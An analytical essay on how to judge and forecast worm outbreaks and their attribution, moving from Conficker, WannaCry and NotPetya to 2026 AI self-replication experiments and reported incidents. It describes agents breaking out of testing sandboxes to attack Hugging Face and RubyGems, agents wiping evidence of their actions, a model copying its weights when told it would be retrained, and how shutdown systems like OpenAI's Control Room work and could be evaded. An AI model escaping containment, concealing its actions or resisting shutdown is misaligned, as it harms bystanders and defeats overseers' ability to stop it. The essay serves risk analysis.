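By June 2011, nobody had claimed Microsoft's reward for information about Conficker's author. A reward of the same size had worked in 2004, when informants led police to Sven Jaschan, a German student who admitted writing the Sasser and Netsky worms. Some accounts say one of the tips came from a classmate he had boasted to, and an author who tells nobody is much harder to find.

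iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* called the failure to identify Conficker's author a key failure of the campaign. The Working Group itself considered the millions of uncleaned machines its biggest failure. Rodney Joffe, one of its directors, acknowledged that there had been no arrests.

The clues to its author's identity in Conficker's code were ambiguous. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard and avoided computers that had one. Some analysts took this to mean that the author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. It could also have been a false trail, since anyone can add such a check, and version B dropped it.

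The first version also sent infected machines to TrafficConverter.biz, a site that paid hackers to distribute fake antivirus software. In an earlier article quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, Krebs considered whether the worm's authors were working with the site or were rivals who wanted to overload it or attract the police. During 12 hours on 24 November 2008, at least 179,000 addresses sent the site more than 83 million requests, apparently for a page that didn't exist. The site therefore gained nothing from the traffic, which a rival could have intended but a partner could equally have caused by mistake.

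In June 2011 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had raided a group that used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software. American authorities, who were investigating the same kind of fraud, estimated that it had cost 960,000 victims $72 million, but did not mention Conficker in their press material. When Krebs asked about the worm, an FBI spokeswoman said only that there were signs that a Conficker variant had been one of the delivery methods. Krebs also noticed that the SBU's photograph of the seized computers was identical to one it had published after an earlier, unrelated raid.

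Even if the SBU was right about the fraud, the people who profited from Conficker may not have written it. The Rendon Group thought the author had probably given a separate criminal group access to the botnet. Bekker reports that Mark Bowden later concluded that most experts now blame Ukrainian criminals, though some still disagree. Bekker also mentions charges against several Ukrainians and a Swede. The Ukrainian explanation is the best available and fits the keyboard check and the fake antivirus software, but its main source is the restricted journal article that Bowden read.

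That article appeared in December 2015, and Bowden reported its findings in 2019. If a question had asked whether anyone would credibly identify Conficker's authors within ten years of its release, the answer would depend on whether to count a publication that most people could not read.

### How governments named WannaCry's author

By late June 2017 the press was reporting that American and British security officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Silicon UK's *United States now joins the UK in officially blaming North Korea* attributes the June finding to the British government, after an investigation by its National Cyber Security Centre. On 27 October the British security minister, Ben Wallace, told the BBC that the government was "as sure as possible", according to Digital Health's *Britain ‘as sure as possible’ that North Korea perpetrated WannaCry cyber-attack* (2017).

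The American announcement came on 18 December, 220 days after the outbreak began. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017) reports that Tom Bossert, the White House adviser, made it in a newspaper article the evening before his press briefing, and that the British Foreign Office then said it was "highly likely" that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus was responsible. A resolver could date the British attribution to June, October or December, and would have to decide whether "highly likely" counts as an attribution.

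At the briefing a reporter suggested that the United States had been slow. Bossert replied that a mistake would have hurt the country's reputation and security more than a faster answer would have helped. He said the hardest part of attribution was finding out who was at the keyboard and on whose behalf, because people working for North Korea can be in other countries. Analysts had compared the tools, servers and habits of the WannaCry attackers with those seen in earlier North Korean attacks, and they also had to examine classified material. Officials shared their analysis with five other governments, which joined in blaming North Korea.

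In *USA blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware outbreak*, Cluley objected that officials would not show the public their evidence. The objection is fair. Bossert admitted he could not share some of the evidence, and the support of five allies who had seen the American analysis is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be. Microsoft's conclusion is more useful, because Bossert said the company had itself traced the attack to groups linked to the North Korean government.

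The governments that agreed on who was responsible disagreed about the motive. Silicon UK reports the British view that North Korea wanted money. Bossert thought the attackers mainly wanted to cause havoc, because a serious extortionist would have unlocked the computers of victims who paid. An analyst called Lawson, quoted in RUSI's *NSA, British security officials* (2017), could see no strategic logic in the attack but did not question the attribution. So even a confident attribution did not establish how far the worm was meant to spread. Bossert said the pattern of damage reflected the quality of each victim's defences rather than the attackers' intent.

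The meaning of "author" is also debatable. WannaCry's creators used a leaked American tool to break into computers, and Bossert described their program as assembled from several sources, including other people's work. He rejected the suggestion that the US government shared the blame.

### The dispute over NotPetya

On 1 July 2017, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Russia of involvement in the recent cyberattack. The agency, quoted in RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*, relied partly on data from antivirus companies. It believed the attackers were the same groups that had hit Ukraine's financial, transport and energy systems in December 2016.

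A Kremlin spokesman called the accusation "unfounded", according to DW's *Ukraine* (2017). JURIST's *Ukraine says Russia behind recent cyber attack* (2017) reported that some outside experts also doubted it, because the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft had said they were affected. Russia was still pointing to infections on Russian computers when Britain and the United States blamed it in February 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

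The infections at Russian companies are weak evidence of Russia's innocence. NotPetya spread automatically, so its creators could not choose which companies it reached. If Russia released the worm, the damage to its own companies suggests that the worm spread further than intended. Doubts about Russia's guilt were more reasonable in July 2017, when the only government accusing Russia was in conflict with it and had taken just four days to make the accusation.

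Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, 233 days after its release. The White House statement is four sentences long and contains no technical evidence. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) described the administration as very reluctant to criticise Russia. That reluctance makes the accusation more credible, because officials had a political reason to avoid making it. The date of the announcement may therefore also have depended on politics as much as on the investigation.

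All these statements named a state or a hacking group. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, and in 2020 they charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. A question that required a person's name would have taken far longer to resolve.

### A deadline of 31 December 2017

The answer to "Will a government publicly name the author of this worm by 31 December 2017?" depends on which governments and statements count. For NotPetya, the question resolves "yes" on 1 July, when Ukraine's government named an author. For WannaCry, it resolves "yes" by 27 October at the latest, if a minister's radio interview counts. If the question instead requires the US government to name the author, it resolves "yes" for WannaCry with 13 days to spare but "no" for NotPetya, because the US named an author 46 days after the deadline.

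| Wording | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Any government names the author by 31 December 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| The US government names the author by 31 December 2017 | Yes | No |
| The US government names the author by 31 March 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| The US government names the author within 200 days of release | No | No |
| The US government names the author within a year of release | Yes | Yes |
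| The worm disrupts organisations in at least ten countries by 31 December 2017 | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the second row differ mostly because of when the worms were released, not because of differences between the worms or the investigations. American officials had 233 days before the deadline to name WannaCry's author and took 220. NotPetya came out later in the year, so they had only 187 days to name its author, and they took 233. If the worms had swapped release dates and each investigation had taken just as long, the answers would have swapped too. The United States would have named NotPetya's author on 31 December, the last permitted day, and WannaCry's on 2 February.

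Counting from the release date removes this problem, but the limit still has to be long enough. This method also requires a reliable release date, which investigators had for WannaCry but not for Stuxnet.

Another solution is to add a grace period, so that the outbreak must happen by the deadline but evidence about its author can arrive up to a year later. Both worms would easily pass a question with an outbreak deadline of 31 December 2017. Mirai, released in 2016, would pass the same question with a deadline one year earlier, because its creators pleaded guilty about three weeks before the grace period would have ended. Stuxnet would fail however long the grace period was if the question required an official admission. However, forecasters might have to wait an extra year for an answer, which would be of little use to those who wanted an early warning.

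Both changes still leave forecasters predicting what officials will choose to announce. Someone who was certain in August 2017 that Russia had released NotPetya could reasonably have given a low probability that the White House would say so by December. Leaving the author out of the criteria avoids this problem, and the question in the last row of the table could have resolved within days of each outbreak.

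### What investigators can learn from a known author

A question that leaves out the author is easier to resolve, but its answer cannot show whether the author could have stopped the worm. If a program's author is unknown, nobody can ask what they intended, whether they tried to stop it, or whether they kept a way to do so.

Identifying a worm's author does not always reveal the worm's purpose. Morris was tried and appealed, yet Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, still treated the worm's true purpose as unknown 15 years after its release and tried to infer it from the code. Orman was more definite about control, listing among the worm's design flaws its inability to trace or control its own progress, which researchers could establish without Morris's help.

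Naming the state behind a worm is less useful than having a suspect in custody. Wallace said that arresting anyone over WannaCry would be "challenging" because a hostile state was involved, according to The Week's *UK blames North Korea for WannaCry NHS hack*. Investigators have therefore been unable to ask WannaCry's programmers whether they meant the web address in their code as a kill switch.

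Finding an author can also make it possible to stop the software. Defenders needed only the author's signing key to delete the older versions of Conficker. If police had found the author and recovered the key, the defenders could have sent a signed deletion order to every machine that called in. Something similar may have happened with Mozi after China arrested its creators.

A question about loss of control should therefore include a rule for cases where nobody identifies the author. It could resolve based on the code by default, but court records or a verified statement from the author could change the answer if they appear within a year. The Morris worm would resolve "yes" and the original WannaCry "no", because only WannaCry's code gave its creators a way to stop most of the spread. Conficker A and B would resolve "yes" only while the defenders kept blocking their domain names, and the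 question would also need a rule for whether the police finding the key would change that to "no".

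## What AI systems have done that resembles a worm

The Morris worm, Conficker and WannaCry could enter other computers only by routes written into their code. In 2026 researchers demonstrated AI systems that worked out for themselves how to break into test machines and then installed working copies of AI models there. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had attacked real organisations during testing. No one has reported that any of these AI systems left a copy running that nobody could shut down.

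### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability to replicate into four parts. A model must obtain resources such as computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run a copy on new hardware and keep that copy running. Oliver Sourbut, a co-author, also distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out and full escape.

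An AI system breaks in when it gains access to a computer it has no permission to use. It breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its developers run it in. It escapes fully only if a copy that can keep running ends up on computers the developers don't control. A model that breaks into a practice server on its developers' orders has not broken out. A model can also break out and attack strangers over the internet without fully escaping, if its weights stay on the developers' computers, where someone can still switch it off.

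### Copying on request

Early experiments did not test whether models could break into other machines. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that 11 of 32 models could copy themselves when prompted to. One of these models succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the machine it was copying itself to. This is evidence that models can install complicated software, which is a large part of replication, but not that they can break into a machine.

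*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American group Palisade Research, also tested whether AI could break into the server where it set up the copy. The researchers gave an AI agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps) a single instruction to get into a vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

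| Agent | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
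| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The widely reported rise from 6% to 81% compares two versions of Claude that Anthropic released nine months apart. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for the older model and from about 65% to 90% for the newer one, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, Claude did not copy itself. Its weights are on Anthropic's servers, out of the agent's reach, so the researchers had it install Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. Only the Qwen models reproduced themselves in the strict sense, and the best of them succeeded in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, especially an open-weight model, which people can retrain not to refuse.

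The main criticism of the study is that its targets were easy to attack, and Air and colleagues largely concede this. Each server had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, and each stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. A model spreading on the open internet would have to find vulnerable servers with GPUs, the powerful processors that large models need. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

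These concessions limit what the 81% means, but older models mostly failed against the same easy servers. One outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also thought the trend was the new finding. Experts in the article considered criminals using AI, the danger covered by GovAI's survey on AI-aided worms, a more immediate worry than AI acting alone.

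In another experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, which copied itself to one in Finland, which copied itself to one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept making new ones at that pace, their number would double about as fast as Conficker's infections did on its first day. But this model failed most of the time when it tried to make a single copy. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would work about once in 27 tries.

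### A worm on a closed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), mainly from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, tested a worm on a whole network instead of a chain. Their worm uses an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it finds. In each of 15 runs, they released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, workstations and household devices, and left it alone for seven days.

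On average the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The paper gives the first percentage as 73.8%, but that seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws that the worm correctly identified.

Most attempts to take over a machine failed, but other copies could try again later. Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full access in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw stopped WannaCry from entering a machine, but a worm like this one could look for another flaw.

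The conditions were very favourable to the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. The share of machines reached therefore does not indicate how far such a worm would spread in a real company.

The 61.8% also came from runs in which the worm was not fully self-sufficient. To save equipment, the researchers ran the AI model on a shared pool of GPUs, and the worm's copies sent their queries there. In a separate test, the worm installed both the model and a copy of itself on a new machine with its own GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

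In the simulated network, only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. The worm can survive the loss of one of them, because a copy that loses contact with one GPU machine can turn to another, and Guan and colleagues argue that it therefore has no single point of failure. But if defenders disconnected all five machines able to run the model, the copies on the other 28 would have no model to direct them, much like a botnet that has lost its command servers.

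Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. By contrast, people had to make all of Mirai's variants. Because a copy of the worm might have altered its own logs, the researchers counted a machine as infected only if an independent check of the machine confirmed what the logs showed. They also placed the worm's containment controls outside the simulated machines, where it couldn't change them.

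### Cheap devices at home

Both studies relied on GPUs that cost thousands of dollars. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which they asked whether small models could spread across household devices instead. They concluded that small models may be months away from this ability, and predicted that the number of copies would double within days.

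They tested parts of the process separately. In one experiment, a model with nine billion parameters (weights) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers themselves divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost $55 each according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, typically parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes.

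That is slow, but a botnet can contain many boxes. Kimwolf's two million devices would make about 133,000 groups of 15, which at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce 52,000 tokens a second in total. 华尔街见闻 gives the study's estimate as 80,000, roughly the output of 40 high-end data-centre GPUs, so the estimate is presumably based on faster groups. Even 52,000 may be optimistic, because the 15 boxes shared one local network and Kimwolf's are scattered among homes.

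The third experiment came closest to a worm. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, had to spread a much smaller model across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

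Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the imitation devices accepted connections without a login, and the researchers regard their results as an upper limit on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it.

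Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about the first two, at least for the experiment with eight machines, where GLM-5.2 copied a different model and did not have to break into anything. His third point is less convincing, because GLM-5.2 carried out the whole cycle of copying. Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that is small enough to run on these devices and can also direct its own spread among them.

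The doubling time is forecast rather than measured. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become two million in about nine weeks. Defenders who noticed the spread would have far longer to respond than they had with WannaCry.

### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

In all of these experiments, people had given the AI system the task of spreading. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to replicate from its tendency to do so, and they measured only the ability. They cite Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

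Other researchers have induced models to try to copy themselves. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it then had an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. In another experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure. These results suggest that a model could attempt this without being told to, but the researchers had arranged the circumstances to see whether it would.

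### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 8 July, agents reached the internet. They were looking for material that would help them pass the tests and worked out that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, might have it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

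On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent, with substantial help from its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the authorities before OpenAI realised its models were involved, as thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* points out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

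Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, 13 days after the agents reached the internet and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Most of the worms took far longer to attribute, but their creators were hiding, whereas OpenAI had the records and chose to publish.

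OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. By 26 May agents in other training runs had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the time it happened. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before agents got out again. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios put the warnings in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

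Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either model's weights left the company's computers. The agents sent instructions to Hugging Face's servers from outside, so those servers resembled a small botnet, with AI agents in place of the human operator. The attack was not a worm, because no copy of either model was running on the machines the agents had entered. OpenAI could therefore end it by stopping the models on its own systems.

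The shutdown took longer than the announcement might suggest. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but they then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. The company had missed it even though it was searching its own computers, while Conficker's defenders had to deal with millions of machines that belonged to strangers.

Much of this chronology is based on OpenAI's own records. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two AI risk research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. When OpenAI published its report in August, METR and Redwood were due to publish their findings independently. Only outsiders with access to the logs can check whether the company's list of affected systems is complete.

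People disagreed about whether the models had gone out of control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, denied that they had run amok. Justin Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, called the incident one of the first real examples of a loss-of-control scenario. Woodward has a point if running amok implies rebellion, because the models were trying to pass a test. But OpenAI did not intend the attack and did not know about it at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. In the terms used for worms, OpenAI lost control of how far the models reached but kept the ability to stop them.

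### Other incidents

Before the attack on Hugging Face, a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science.

In August, the AI Security Institute announced that agents it was testing, which used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the agents tried to trick people into adding malware to a public software project. It also reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident alongside the institute's announcement. According to Fortune (2026), the agents using Mythos also wiped evidence of what they had done. The institute found the activity when it investigated,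 but a tester that relied on the agents' own records could have missed it, as the Toronto and Cambridge team had feared with their worm.

Fortune also quotes an objection to calling such agents "rogue", which is that Anthropic's agents had done exactly what people told them to do. This is a reasonable objection to the word but a less persuasive defence of the tests, because an instruction to complete a task is not permission to attack bystanders.

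In September, three people outside OpenAI, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May (described on a programmer's blog, Willison 2026). OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. A forecasting question about whether OpenAI's agents would attack an outside organisation by the end of June 2026 could therefore have resolved "no" on 1 July and needed correcting in September. The attack on Hugging Face would not have changed the answer because it came after the deadline.

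OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was another case of a model breaking out, but the pause is evidence that the company could still stop its models.

### What nobody has reported

Sourbut's distinction separates these cases better than the word "rogue" does.

| Case | Did people tell it to spread? | Broke in? | Broke out? | Full escape? |
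|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's replication tests | Yes | Yes, to easy targets | No | No |
| Toronto and Cambridge worm | Yes | Yes, through planted flaws | No | No |
| Anthropic's eight machines | Yes | No, they required no login | No | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | No | Not reported | Yes, to a limited extent | None known |

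The experiments produced working copies, but only because people had asked for them and supplied the machines. In the incidents, models got out and attacked strangers without anyone intending it, but they are not known to have copied themselves. To escape fully, a model would have to both get out and make a working copy of itself, and the copy would need computers where it could keep running unnoticed or out of reach.

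Finding those computers is a serious obstacle for the largest models, because few machines can run them and the owners of those machines tend to notice when someone else is using them. The obstacle is smaller for small open-weight models, which also don't need to escape from a developer's server because their weights are already public. For these models, the question is whether a copy can spread and keep running without a person's help.

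The lack of any reported escape is only partly reassuring. Hugging Face detected the July attack because the agents were active on its servers, but the attack on RubyGems took about four months to become public. An escaped copy that used little computing power and attacked nobody would leave investigators much less evidence.

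## Which tests carry over to AI systems

One view is that an AI-driven worm is simply malware with an operator, because somebody has to write and release it, as with WannaCry. If so, investigators can judge it with the tests they already have. The 2026 experiments fit this view fairly well. Guan and colleagues started their worm from an attacker's machine, and it broke into computers through well-known kinds of flaw. Like the Morris worm, it needed no orders after its release.

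The view is right about most worms that run on stolen machines, and criminals may well build those first. It works less well when a developer loses control of a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did in July 2026, because no stranger's machine then holds a copy. It also works less well for models that anyone may download, because they run on many computers whose owners installed them on purpose. Each of the old tests relied on an assumption about how malware behaves, and some of those assumptions don't hold for AI systems.

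### Machines, copies or computing power

Counts of infected machines rely on a worm having many small, similar copies that either call an address defenders can take over or scan the internet at random. An AI system need not do either, and a large model may run as a few copies on rented servers that do no scanning. It can also change its methods from one target to the next. In one run that Guan and colleagues illustrate, their worm took over more than 20 machines, using a different weakness for almost every one, including a flaw in a printer and a password key that someone had left in a program. Because its methods varied so much, the worm had no single repeated pattern by which a network telescope could recognise it.

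It is also unclear what to count. Each machine in a botnet usually runs one copy of the malware, so the number of machines is a reasonable guide to the number of copies. That is not true of AI systems. Suppose two of them are running without permission. The first is a worm on 10,000 home routers and cameras and 20 stolen servers with eight GPUs each. The small devices cannot run the model, so an agent on each one sends its queries to the servers, each of which runs one copy. The second system uses stolen money to rent 50 of the same servers. Each server runs one copy of the model, and each copy directs 100 agents at once. The first system has more machines and more agents, but the second has more copies of the model.

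| Unit | Worm on stolen devices | System on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,020 | 50 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Running copies of the model | 20 | 50 |
| GPUs | 160 | 400 |

The worm runs on 200 times as many machines as the rented system and has twice as many agents. But the rented system has two and a half times as many copies of the model and two and a half times the computing power. A question about whether an AI system will spread to 1,000 machines would resolve "yes" for the worm and "no" for the rented system, even though the rented system can do more work.

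Computing power is probably the best guide to what a system could do at a given moment, but outsiders would struggle to measure it. Chips also differ in speed. If the rented system moved to GPUs that were twice as fast, it could do the same work with 200 instead of 400, so the number of GPUs would halve while its computing power stayed the same. A question writer would have to convert the total into equivalents of one named chip.

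The number of running copies is more useful for judging a takedown. If defenders disconnected the worm's 20 servers, 99.8% of the infected machines would remain infected, but no model would be directing them. Somebody could later start up a copy of the weights stored on a disconnected disk, but none of the four units includes such copies.

The number of AIs that escaped in the attack on Hugging Face can similarly be put anywhere from zero to 1,200, depending on what is counted. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over this attack and others. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack itself to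 hundreds of agents acting together. By OpenAI's account, the agents used two models and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. As far as anyone knows, no copy of either model left OpenAI's computers.

The company that hosts a model is well placed to count the agents using it, because each agent must send its queries there. Its logs resemble those of a sinkhole that every copy has to contact. But outsiders cannot read the logs, and the company may have to report its own failure. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents involved about 80 agents or many thousands.

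Some AI worms might be easier to count. If small models spread across household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect, they would need many devices, and those sharing a model would have to exchange data constantly. Investigators could learn to recognise this traffic, much as they learned to recognise Mirai's scans, so the old methods are worth keeping for small models. Counting large models on rented servers would depend on the cloud companies that own the servers.

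### Telling a worm's copies from lawful ones

Tracing a worm's lineage assumes that unauthorised copies stand out. When researchers find Mirai on a camera, for example, they don't have to ask whether the owner wanted it there. Open-weight models don't meet this assumption, because many people download them lawfully and a copy installed by a worm can be identical to one installed by a student. Comparing the files would show which model it was but not how it got there. An altered copy is no more suspicious than an unaltered one, because many users retrain models for their own purposes.

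Investigators could look for the software around the model instead. In Guan and colleagues' worm, this includes a memory, a set of tools for working on other machines, and a program that directs the model. The researchers have restricted access to this software, so finding it on a stranger's server would be good evidence that the worm had got out, and better evidence than finding the model. But the worm sometimes rewrote its own code during the experiment, and a person could also edit it to remove whatever investigators were looking for.

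The lineage test works much better for a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. Nobody else should have a copy, so finding one on an outsider's computer would be strong evidence of theft or escape. The developer would probably have to confirm the match, because outsiders would not have the original weights to compare. It might be reluctant, though it would also have an urgent reason to find any other copies.

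An agent might also persist without copying its model. OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to tools so that it can act on a user's behalf. Each agent's instructions and memories, which distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, are stored in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the program, and the model can stay on the servers of the company that runs it. To copy itself, an agent would need to upload its files to another server, install OpenClaw there and start it. People who have studied this possibility call such agents "personality self-replicators".

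The text files total about 50 kilobytes, which makes them far easier to move than a model. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much space. At 10 megabits a second, a typical upload speed for a slow home connection, sending the weights would take more than nine days, while sending the text files would take about 0.04 seconds. A developer might notice the weights leaving its network, but not the text files.

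Such an agent's lineage could quickly become hard to define. Suppose an agent running on one company's model adds notes to its files and copies them to a second server. Two days later the company closes the agent's account, and the copy switches to an open-weight model. Someone comparing only the models would think the two agents were unrelated, although their files would show that one descended from the other. Agents could also combine parts of each other's files, so some would have several parents. Many lawful agents start from the same templates, so similar wording in two agents' files would not prove that one descended from the other.

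The practical danger may be smaller than this suggests. Even the people who raised the concern compare the likely harm to that of computer viruses, not to an AI takeover. The agent needs money for servers and usually for the model, and it has to get past sign-up pages designed to keep automated programs out. If only a few companies run models that are good enough, those companies can close its accounts. But this protection weakens as open-weight models improve, because an agent that runs its own model doesn't need an account with those companies.

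### Surviving an attempt at removal

The test that carries over best is whether a program is still running after a serious attempt to remove it. It works for copies of any size, however they spread and whoever wrote them, as long as the attempt was real and outsiders can detect the copies that remain. It also comes closest to what people want to know about an AI system that no one can shut down.

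In one respect, this test should work better for AI than it did for malware. Conficker's creators never said whether they had tried to stop the worm, but an AI company is usually easy to identify, has strong reasons to stop a model that is attacking strangers, and keeps records of its own actions.

A company can quickly stop a model running on its own servers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for models in development, including a system called Control Room. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop a job.

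凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room halts a job. A monitoring system sends it the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

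OpenAI can fully recall jobs running in its research systems. Each job must keep requesting permission to run, so the company can stop any of them without finding the individual machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this permission system connects every research workload that draws output from a model. It doesn't cover customer services, but 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has other ways to take those offline.

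The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. Much more time can pass around that decision, as it did at OpenAI on 20 September, before the company announced Control Room. A research model had found a way to contact a chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The episode may have lasted 2 hours and 48 minutes, and a faster halt would have helped only if something had triggered it.

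OpenAI's system has no effect on weights running on a stranger's machine, because they can run without OpenAI's permission. The same is true of open-weight models from the day of their release. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm needed no commercial AI provider, so no provider could refuse its requests or cut it off. As with Conficker, removing the worm from the internet would require thousands of owners to clean their own machines.

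An agent that keeps its files on one company's server and uses another company's model falls between these cases. The model's provider can cut it off in moments, but must find it first. That could be hard, because AI companies process tens of trillions of tokens a day and a cautious agent would try to look like an ordinary customer. The provider could still stop it by switching off the model for everyone, but that might make regaining control "extremely costly", which is enough to meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. A question writer would have to say whether an agent counts as stoppable if the provider can stop it only by cutting off every customer.

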